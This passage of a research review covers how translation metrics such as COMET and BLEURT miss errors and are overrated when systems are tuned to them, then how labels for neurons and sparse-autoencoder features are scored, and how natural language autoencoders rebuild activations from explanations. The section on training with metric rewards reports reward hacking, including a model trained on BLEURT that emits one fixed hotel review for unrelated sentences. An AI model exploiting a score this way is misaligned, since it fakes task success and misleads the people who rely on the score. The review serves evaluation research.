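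Amrhein and Sennrich used this method to look for blind spots in COMET. For each sentence, they generated 100 candidate translations between German and English and compared the ones different metrics selected. For a sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, chrF++ (a version of chrF) selected "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970," while COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." The COMET choice reads slightly better but has the wrong year, even though most of the 100 candidates had the right one.

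The researchers then checked the numbers in the chosen translations by hand. They found genuine errors in 4.4% of them when the translations were chosen with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, but 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with another, which was trained on annotators' error counts. Using COMET also led to more mistakes in people's names. In one headline, the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene".

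To measure the cause directly, they made small changes to correct translations and recorded how far the COMET score fell. For German to English, with human translations for comparison, changing one digit of a number lowered the score by 0.041 on average, and changing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.410. Yet readers can usually tell what a misspelt noun should be, while a wrong digit looks normal and changes the meaning.

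An earlier test at WMT had seemed to show that COMET handled numbers well, because it mostly scored a correct translation above the same translation with the numbers swapped. The findings are compatible because even a small penalty puts the right translation first when the number is the only difference. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a slightly smoother phrase can raise the score by more than a wrong year lowers it.

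Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by retraining it with about 61,000 added examples that had altered numbers and names and lowered ratings. Translations chosen with the retrained version were better, but in most comparisons they still contained more mismatched numbers and names than translations chosen with BLEU or chrF++. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers, and different rare names, in very similar ways, which would be hard to change by later training.

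This study covered one language pair and versions of COMET from 2020 and 2021, and nobody rated the overall quality of the chosen translations. In other studies, people have often preferred translations chosen by a learned metric to ordinary output. Choosing translations this way can therefore improve them while introducing errors the metric does not detect.

When researchers evaluate a system with a metric that has already influenced its output, the score exaggerates the improvement. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference. Pombal and colleagues had the translation model Tower-v2-7B generate 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence, then used COMET to choose among them. The average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38. By a published conversion, that gain would normally mean that people prefer the new output more than 90%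 of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider this an overestimate here. Meanwhile, BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21, and chrF from 43.23 to 39.75.

Fewer shared words don't necessarily mean a worse translation, so the researchers also compared COMET with human scores, using a larger Tower model that had entered WMT in 2024. COMET scores were again too high for the quality that people reported. The model ranked first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

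Researchers aware of the problem often choose output with one metric and evaluate it with another. Pombal and colleagues found that this offers limited protection, because learned metrics have similar designs and training data and so tend to share biases. Choosing output with BLEURT, another learned metric, also inflated COMET scores, though less. Language models used as judges had the same problem. When one such judge, Prometheus 2, chose Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while the COMET score fell.

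They also developed a correction, MintAdjust, which estimates the score COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not influenced the output. It learns the usual relation between COMET and other metrics from systems that did not use COMET, then predicts the COMET score from those other metrics. The improvement was small. On a measure of agreement with human rankings where 1 is perfect, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. Among the strongest systems, they scored 0.685 and 0.678. The best variant reached 0.866 across all systems, so the method may have room to improve, but it still relies on metrics that may share COMET's biases.

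### Training a system on its score

Training a system on a metric gives it many more chances to find the metric's weaknesses. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary translation models, then trained them further to raise one metric at a time. The table shows how much other metrics for English to German had changed when the chosen one peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

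| Metric used in training | Change in BLEU | Change in BLEURT | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15.0% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −79.8% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT learned to output the same German hotel review for very different sentences. The review praises the hotel's location and helpful staff in clumsy German that includes a nonexistent word ("hilfehilfsbereit"). One version appeared 689 times in a test of 3,003 sentences, and a nearly identical one appeared 386 times. BLEURT compares a translation with the reference and does not use the source. It gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations. The model trained on BARTScore to translate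 into English produced a simpler one, the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

The researchers trace the hotel review to the translation models' training data, which contained many similar reviews. That made such sentences easy to produce, and BLEURT did not penalise them, possibly because its training data came partly from the same collections. BARTScore measures how probable a language model finds a text, so it may give high scores to text that is easy to generate.

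These translations were obviously useless, even without human ratings. The collapse depended on the metric and the language. Training on BLEURT did not cause it for translation into English, and training on COMET did not cause it in any of the six directions. The quality of the COMET-trained model is harder to assess. Its BLEU score fell by 15%, which could mean freer wording or errors like the ones Amrhein and Sennrich found, and Yan and colleagues did not collect human ratings that would show which. When they added a training term that rewarded the right words alongside the metric score, the metrics became more robust and the translations improved.

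Researchers now usually do this kind of training with reinforcement learning, in which the system produces translations and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking is when a system exploits flaws in the score instead of doing the task better. *RIVAL* (2025) notes that early work used BLEU as the reward, while recent systems use learned metrics or preferences.

The reported gains are often large. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the largest model's average MetricX error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09. COMET scores also rose, for instance from 81.6 to 83.5 for a smaller model, although training had not targeted COMET. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the findings on metric interference show why a second learned metric is not an independent check. *CAT-Translate* (2026) also used MetricX as its main reward, combined with other terms to offset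 the weaknesses of any one metric.

Human judges have confirmed some of these gains. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, tuned a system on quality estimation scores, and human evaluation supported the improvement. *Mending the Holes* (2026) describes a reward modified to make it harder to exploit. Annotators compared a model trained on this reward with an existing model, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, in a blind test. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the new model's translation in 42% of cases and rated the two equal in 34%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. The annotators did not compare the new model with one trained on the unmodified reward, so their ratings do not show how much the modification helped.

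### How WMT treats systems tuned to the metrics

WMT 2025 provides the clearest comparison between a tuned system's metric scores and its human ratings. The organisers first ranked the entries automatically, and for most languages they combined five scores: CometKiwi, MetricX, XCOMET and two versions of GEMBA. They included GEMBA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use metrics to choose their output, but some participants had used GEMBA itself as a training reward.

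One of these was Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers used reinforcement learning with XCOMET and GEMBA as the reward. It came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. In the human evaluation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini for all the languages below. The human scores are out of 100 and come from Kocmi and colleagues, and the ranks include the human translation as an entry.

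| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system: it was the best entry in the category for smaller, open systems in 10 language pairs, and it beat Gemini in Chinese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its training may explain why the metrics overrated it. They saw similar shifts for other entries, at least some of which had also used metrics in training or to choose their output. There were no human ratings of a version without this training, so the results don't show whether it made the translations better or worse.

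The Arabic result has a more specific cause. Many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety that the task asked for, and annotators gave this output very low marks. Quality estimation metrics would probably miss the error because they usually have no input that identifies the target language. The translations may have conveyed the meaning well, so the systems failed more at following the task than at adequacy. However, CometKiwi does penalise some wrong output. In the organisers' test, untranslated source text scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human translations.

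The metrics also affected which systems people evaluated. The organisers could afford human evaluation for about 18 systems per language pair. They took the eight smaller, open systems with the highest automatic scores, then filled the remaining places in order of those scores. Systems that missed the cut kept their automatic rank as their official result. A system tuned to the metrics could therefore take a place from a better system that was not tuned to them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, had warned participants that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and that the human ranking would replace it.

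The next year's rules, in WMT26 (2026), went further and called for people to evaluate every system except obviously broken ones and, if there were too many entries, perhaps the weakest. The organisers also stopped publishing a preliminary automatic ranking and planned to have annotators compare translations with one another.

WMT does not forbid tuning. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that generated a pool of translations for each passage and had language models vote on them in pairs. On the previous year's test, this worked clearly better than picking the translation with the highest individual score. Under the new rules, such a system gains an advantage in the official ranking only if people also find its translations better.

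Metrics might still influence the evaluation through the references. WMT26 (2026) provided references for only some language pairs in its separate competition for metrics. These references were machine translations that people had corrected, or that the organisers had selected and reviewed automatically. If a metric helps to select a reference, systems tuned to similar metrics may look better than they are.

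### Where the metrics work well

Metrics are most useful for comparing whole systems, because errors in the scores of individual sentences partly cancel out over a large test set. Rank correlations calculated from Kocmi and colleagues' published results show how closely the automatic ranking matched the human one in 2025. The correlation is about 0.95 for the 18 systems that people evaluated from English to Icelandic, and Shy-hunyuan-MT is one of the few systems clearly out of place near the top. It is about 0.69 from English to Russian. It is about −0.27 from English to Egyptian Arabic, because many of the highest-scoring systems used the wrong variety of Arabic.

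The Icelandic systems were easy to rank because they differed so much, with human scores from 10.5 to 77.6. The Russian ones ranged only from 56.2 to 83.4. Pombal and colleagues saw the same pattern in comparisons that involved the tuned Tower system. On their measure of agreement with human rankings, COMET scored 0.83 over all systems but 0.68 when the other systems were also strong. For pairs of individual translations, COMET's scores matched human preferences in just under half of cases, though under a strict rule that counted a human tie as a match only if COMET's scores were also tied. Metrics also rank individual passages differently from one another. In 24% of cases at WMT in 2025, two metrics placed the same translation at least 60% of the ranking's length apart.

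Small metrics can compete with much larger models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi, then three years old and with only 550 million parameters, on pairs of translations that people had rated similarly. CometKiwi identified the better translation about as often as much larger language models in German, and more often in Chinese. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) found that open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human judgements of whole translation systems better than traditional neural metrics did.

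Human ratings are imperfect too. At WMT in 2025, the correlation between annotators who rated the same translations was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Some Serbian annotators marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, and gave such passages scores from 10 to 90. Noise in the human ratings therefore accounts for part of the gap between metrics and people, but it would not explain why tuned systems in particular do better with the metrics than with people.

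### Three faults that carry over to explanations

The translation metrics have three faults that could also affect scores for explanations of activations. They make little use of the source text, so a scorer given an activation and a written summary may mostly compare the explanation with the summary. They are insensitive to small errors that change the meaning, such as a missing "not", a wrong year or, in the treaty example, Paris in place of Vienna. They also become less valid when systems are optimised to raise them, so a score that correctly ranks explainers built without it may overrate one trained on it.

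## Scoring labels for neurons and features by predicting when they fire

Researchers can check a label for a neuron or feature without the human reference they would need to check a translation. The label implies that the neuron or feature will fire (become active) on some texts and not on others, and researchers can record whether it does. But they have to choose which texts to test, and many of the problems with label scores come from that choice.

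### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that most later work has followed. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model:

1. They ran GPT-2 XL over a large collection of text and recorded each neuron's activation at every token.
2. They showed GPT-4 the texts on which a neuron was most active and asked for a short label.
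3. They gave GPT-4 the label and a set of texts without the activations, and asked it to predict the activation at each token.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The last step gives the simulation score. If aᵢ is the true activation at token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the test texts, then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

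A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. OpenAI, which did the work, reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper tasks with yes-or-no answers. In detection, a model reads the label and a whole text, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and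 between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

Researchers often summarise the answers as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active texts accepted + share of inactive texts rejected)

Another common summary is AUC, the probability that the model rates a random active text above a random inactive one. Random guessing gives about 0.5 on both measures.

To see whether these scores match human judgement, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing and detection have different weaknesses. For example, a label that names the right word but omits the context can still score well on fuzzing but will usually score worse on detection.

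### How labels that are too broad or too narrow can score well

*Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* (EleutherAI, 2024) gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Suppose there are a million short texts, and the feature fires on 100 of them: strongly on 50 that contain "don't stop", and weakly on 50 that contain "won't stop". Another 900 texts contain "stop" in other contexts, and the feature doesn't fire on any of them. Precision is the share of texts matching a label that make the feature fire. Recall is the share of texts making the feature fire that match the label. The last three columns give the balanced accuracy that a perfect reader of the label would usually get with different test texts.

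| Label | Precision | Recall | 5 strongest texts, 5 random ones | 50 active texts of all strengths, 50 random ones | 50 active texts of all strengths, 50 inactive ones with "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the five strongest texts and five random ones, all three labels get full marks. The strongest texts all contain "don't stop", so they do not show that the narrow label is too narrow. The broad label would lose marks only if one of the random texts contained "stop", which has a less than half a per cent chance of happening. Adding texts with weaker activations reveals the narrow label's error, but only inactive texts that nearly fit the label can reveal the broad label's error.

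These faults correspond to addition and omission in translation. The broad label adds texts on which the feature does not fire, and the narrow one omits texts on which it does. A label's length does not indicate which fault it has. "The word 'stop'" covers too much because it leaves out a condition, just as a translation that drops "not" makes a claim absent from the source. The adequacy task in the ARPA evaluations would also have missed additions, because judges looked only for content from the professional translation.

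Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the texts that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific but often failed on weaker activations. Labels written from texts across the whole range of activations could be too broad. They point out that testing labels only on the strongest-activating texts would not have revealed this difference.

Evaluations published in late 2026 still vary widely in the texts they use. For *ScopeSAE* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and asked it for both a description and a score. They checked GPT-4o's judgements against those of human annotators, but strong activations alone cannot show that a description is too broad. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive texts for each feature. If r⁺ is the share of active texts that the label matches and r⁻ the share of inactive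 texts that it correctly rejects, the score is

2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

A label vague enough to fit every text scores zero, because r⁻ is zero. But the label "the word 'stop'" would usually get a perfect score if the inactive texts were random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test that uses active texts from every quarter of the activation range, random inactive texts, and up to 50 inactive texts on which a similar feature fires. The labels and the test texts come from separate articles, and two language models each test the labels the other wrote.

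### What high-scoring labels got wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 labels that Bills and colleagues had given a simulation score of at least 0.8. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, then recorded whether the neuron fired. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. They also checked the test sentences by hand.

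The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence, failed to fire on "Thursday" in another, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels still averaged 0.56 on F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), while labels from randomly chosen neurons scored zero.

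The original scores came from ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones, as in the first test in the table. Huang and colleagues show that the label "year 2000 and 2001" could get a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on "2000", because a random text is very unlikely to contain "2001".

The simulation score and F1 were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.1), but all 300 labels came from the top of the simulation score's range, so we can infer little about the score in general. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had said only that labels scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Some of the false negatives may therefore be weak activations that the labels were not meant to cover. Weak activations can't explain the false positives, because in those cases the neuron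 did not fire at all.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. For example, they had the model complete "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of some neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons with high-scoring labels for the relevant concept had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen by directly measuring how strongly they responded to the relevant words had a much larger effect.

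OpenAI had already said that its labels describe only the inputs that activate a neuron, so the labels were not designed to pass the test they failed. The result matters most to people who want to use labels to decide which parts of a model to edit. It may also reflect the neurons as much as the labels, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer.

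They also had trouble deciding what some labels meant. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include other Italian food. A vague label is harder to prove wrong, so a lenient scorer may rate it higher. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a structured language for describing patterns. The resulting labels were as accurate as ordinary English ones, but shorter and more consistent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) kept the labels in English but had an AI agent propose competing labels and write prompts to test them. These prompts can include near misses, which random sampling almost never finds. The resulting labels were better than those written in a single attempt.

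### Sanity checks for the scores

Making a correct label worse should lower its score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked this for 18 scores, using neurons whose best label was known and the list of inputs that fit each label. The missing labels test removed a random half of the inputs from the list, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test added random inputs until the list was twice as long, as if the label were too broad. The table shows how often each score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several vision and language models.

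| Score | Half the inputs removed | Number of inputs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 scores, including F1 and correlation on random inputs, passed both tests. Correlation failed when half of the inputs were those with the strongest activations, as in the sampling Bills and colleagues had used. Adding real but overly general concepts instead of random inputs gave almost the same results.

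The failures occur mainly because many neurons and features rarely fire. In the invented example, the label "the word 'stop'" is wrong about only 900 of the 999,900 inactive texts, so its balanced accuracy over the whole million is 99.95%, compared with 75% for the narrow label. F1 ranks the narrow label higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.18, because it depends on precision, which does not count the inactive texts that a label correctly leaves out.

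Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the scores that passed, but describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. Their advice is hard to follow for rare features. A random sample of 10,000 texts would contain, on average, only one on which the "stop" feature fires. Scoring large random samples would cost too much, so researchers add texts with strong activations. Choosing near misses, as in the last column of the "stop" table, is a practical compromise. It makes balanced accuracy sensitive to broad labels, but the result depends on which near misses the researchers choose.

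### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether label scores show that features come from what a model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with copies of these models whose learned parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

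In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, each occurrence of a word entered the model as fresh random noise, so no feature could respond consistently to any word. The control's scores were close to chance, which shows that the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

The labels for the random networks could still be true. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "stop", and the label "the word 'stop'" would be adequate for it. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. Their measurements support this, since features in the random networks tended to fire on one word or a handful, while features in the trained networks fired on a wider range of words in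 later layers.

The result is therefore a problem mainly for people who take a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found something interesting. Even for them the problem is limited, because the randomised versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the real ones, and earlier work on a single-layer model also found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues recommend always reporting a randomised model's scores alongside the real one's.

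### How the test set-up affects the scores

Researchers often use label scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) measured how much the scores depend on other factors: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. The study tested features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Together, these factors accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder design did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

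Much of this did not show up in average scores. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten features with the highest detection or simulation scores in one random draw overlapped with the top ten in another only about as much as expected by chance. Someone who selects the features with the highest-scoring labels for further study may therefore be selecting mostly by chance.

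Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing scores changed substantially even when van der Ben and colleagues only rephrased the labels. This is surprising given how well fuzzing matched human ratings in the work by Paulo and colleagues, though the two teams used different models and texts. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scoring model throughout, so their results may not hold for other scoring models. Some of the variation between collections of text may also be genuine, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text.

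The way researchers construct test items can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The software marked more tokens in the inactive texts (3.6 on average) than in the active ones (1.9). Chen wrote a rule that counted the marks without using the label or the words of the text. When given the number of marks the software put in inactive texts, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring.

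The language models do not seem to have relied on this clue. Chen rebuilt the tests so that active and inactive texts had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule then did no better than chance, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed. Chen therefore concludes that a high score on such tests is weak evidence for a label, but does not conclude that published rankings of features are wrong.

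A more direct check is to swap the labels between features, much as Gain and colleagues replaced the source sentence to test translation metrics. Chen's results on new texts without such clues show that two models were using the labels. The average simulation score fell from 0.331 with the right labels to 0.013 with swapped ones for Jev, a commercial model, and from 0.194 to 0.019 for the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

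A label may also score badly because the feature itself has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, tested features without labels. They showed people or a language model five texts, four of which activated the feature, and asked them to find the odd one out. People were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy on each feature correlated closely (0.83) with that of Claude Sonnet 3.5. If people can find the odd one out but the label scores badly, the problem is probably the label, though the task cannot show that any particular label is right.

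### Labels for what a feature does to the output

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test whether a label predicts when a feature fires. Šekrst and Geld note that such tests cannot distinguish a label that captures what a feature does from one that captures something correlated with it. OpenAI's own example was a neuron that fires on full stops and might either signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would score well in either case.

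Other features are hard to understand until researchers look at how they affect the model's output. EleutherAI describes one that fires on various function words and punctuation, but makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. A label like "promotes feminine pronouns" would be accurate, but to predict from it when the feature fires, a scorer would have to work out where the model might be about to write such a pronoun.

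Paulo and colleagues proposed a separate score for such labels. They have the model write some texts normally and others while they artificially strengthen the feature. A second model then estimates how probable the label is, given each text:

S = average log p(label | text with the feature strengthened) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

A positive score means the effect on the text makes the label easier to guess. The comparison includes only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can force the model to produce the same words every time, which would be easy to label. On features from the open model Gemma 2 9B, this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so features that were harder to label from their inputs were, on average, somewhat easier to label from their effects.

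A label can accurately describe when a feature fires and still omit what the feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested labels against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output. They compared the usual method, which starts from the texts that activate the feature most strongly, with two methods that start from the output. Combinations of all three methods did best on both tests. The output-based labels were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and in some cases the two together suggested a meaning that neither gave alone.

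### Whether highly scored features are more useful

One practical use of features is steering, in which researchers strengthen a feature while the model is writing to change what it writes about. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and compared their average label scores with how well their features worked for steering. The label score was a language model's accuracy at a detection task. They measured steering by having a language model rate whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

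Autoencoders with higher label scores tended to be slightly better for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.298, so the autoencoder with the higher label score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by about 52% over the best existing selection method, but the correlation with label scores disappeared.

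These results compare averages for whole autoencoders, so they do not show whether an individual feature with a better label steers better. It is also unsurprising that a score based on when features fire is a weak predictor of what happens when someone strengthens them. Label scores are more relevant to people who use features as detectors, for example to flag text on a dangerous topic. But a user who relied on the label "the word 'stop'" would expect the feature to flag all 1,000 texts in the invented example, and it would miss 900 of them.

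## Scoring an explanation by rebuilding the activation from it

A label for a neuron or feature predicts when it will fire, so researchers can test the label on new texts. A description of a single activation makes no such prediction. With NLAs, researchers instead have a second model rebuild the activation from the description alone and measure how close the result is to the original. People use an older version of this test to check machine translation when they cannot read the target language. They translate a text into that language, translate the result back, and compare the back-translation with the original.

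### Round-trip translation

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, noted that the public trusted this test but translation researchers did not, although nobody seemed to have published evidence either way. Somers gave three reasons for distrust. First, a bad result does not show which half of the trip went wrong. A free online system translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, but turned it back into "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Second, a good result can hide a bad translation, because errors on the way back may cancel errors on the way out. The same system turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", then back into "tit for tat". Third, even two good human translators would not restore the original's exact wording.

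Somers then tested the method on four texts of about 100 sentences each, using five online systems. The BLEU scores of the translations had almost no correlation (−0.04) with those of the round trips. Another measure of shared words gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered too weak to be useful. For two of the texts, the system with the best translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

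Somers's explanation was that the systems translated word for word when a sentence was too hard to analyse, and a word-for-word translation is easy to reverse. One sentence began "All of us here are pleased that the courts have acquitted him". Translated into German and back, it began "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released". About two-thirds of the words in the full sentence remained, enough for a BLEU score of 0.59.

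These scores count matching words whether or not the sentence makes sense, and Somers admitted that human judges might have reached a different result. *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation* (Aiken and Park, 2010) used a human judge. It compared ratings of ten passages machine-translated from English to Korean and back with ratings of the same passages machine-translated into English from a person's Korean version, and found a correlation of 0.65. Nobody rated the machine's Korean, so the correlation may only show that some passages are harder to translate than others, or that the same Korean-to-English system produced both sets of English.

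Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, replaced BLEU with neural measures of similarity in meaning. For 22 English-to-German systems, with Google's translator for the return trip, the best of these measures correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, compared with 0.80 for BLEU. The method was much less reliable for some other languages, and for English to Chinese the correlation was only 0.07. They also suspected that some return systems repair faulty translations. In their example, a translation shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", and the return system restores the full name.

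Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, blamed the old negative results on copying, because statistical systems often left unknown words untranslated. One system copied the English word "Biotech" into its German output and got it back unchanged. A better system translated it as "Biotechnologie", which came back as "Biotechnology" and scored lower. When Zhuo and colleagues let six statistical systems copy unknown words, the correlation between translation scores and round-trip scores was between −0.90 and −1.00 in every language pair. When they made the systems drop these words instead, it was at least 0.99. The effect on the systems' ranking was smaller, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 1.00 without copying, so a few unusual systems may account for much of the reversal.

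They found that neural systems copy about half as often, and that round-trip scores predict their ordinary scores well. They also identified systems that relied heavily on copying by checking systems against one another.

Round trips can work for comparing whole systems if the measure compares meanings and copying is rare. But these defences rest on averages over many sentences, so they don't answer Somers's objection about a single sentence. Someone reading an explanation of one activation has the same problem as someone looking at "tit for tat".

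### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the model they want to study. One copy stays as it is and supplies the activations. The second becomes the verbalizer and the third becomes the reconstructor. A round trip has four steps:

1. The unchanged model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer and one position. For the Claude models, they chose a layer two-thirds of the way through. They rescale every activation to the same length.
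2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation in four or five snippets. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers put a scaled copy of h where the model would normally look up that token's numbers. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z.
3. The reconstructor reads z and nothing else except a short fixed prompt. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from. A learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ.
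4. The researchers calculate the error, which is the squared distance between the two activations, ‖h − ĥ‖².

The verbalizer never receives the original text, and the reconstructor never receives h, so anything the reconstructor learns about this particular activation has to come through z. The quantity that training tries to reduce, the loss, is the average error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The fraction of variance explained compares this with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

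FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because each explanation comes with a known right answer, h. Each step adjusts the model slightly to bring ĥ closer to h. Nobody knows what the best explanation would be, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several explanations for each activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and training makes the explanations with the smallest errors more likely. Both models change at every step, and each update treats the other model as fixed.

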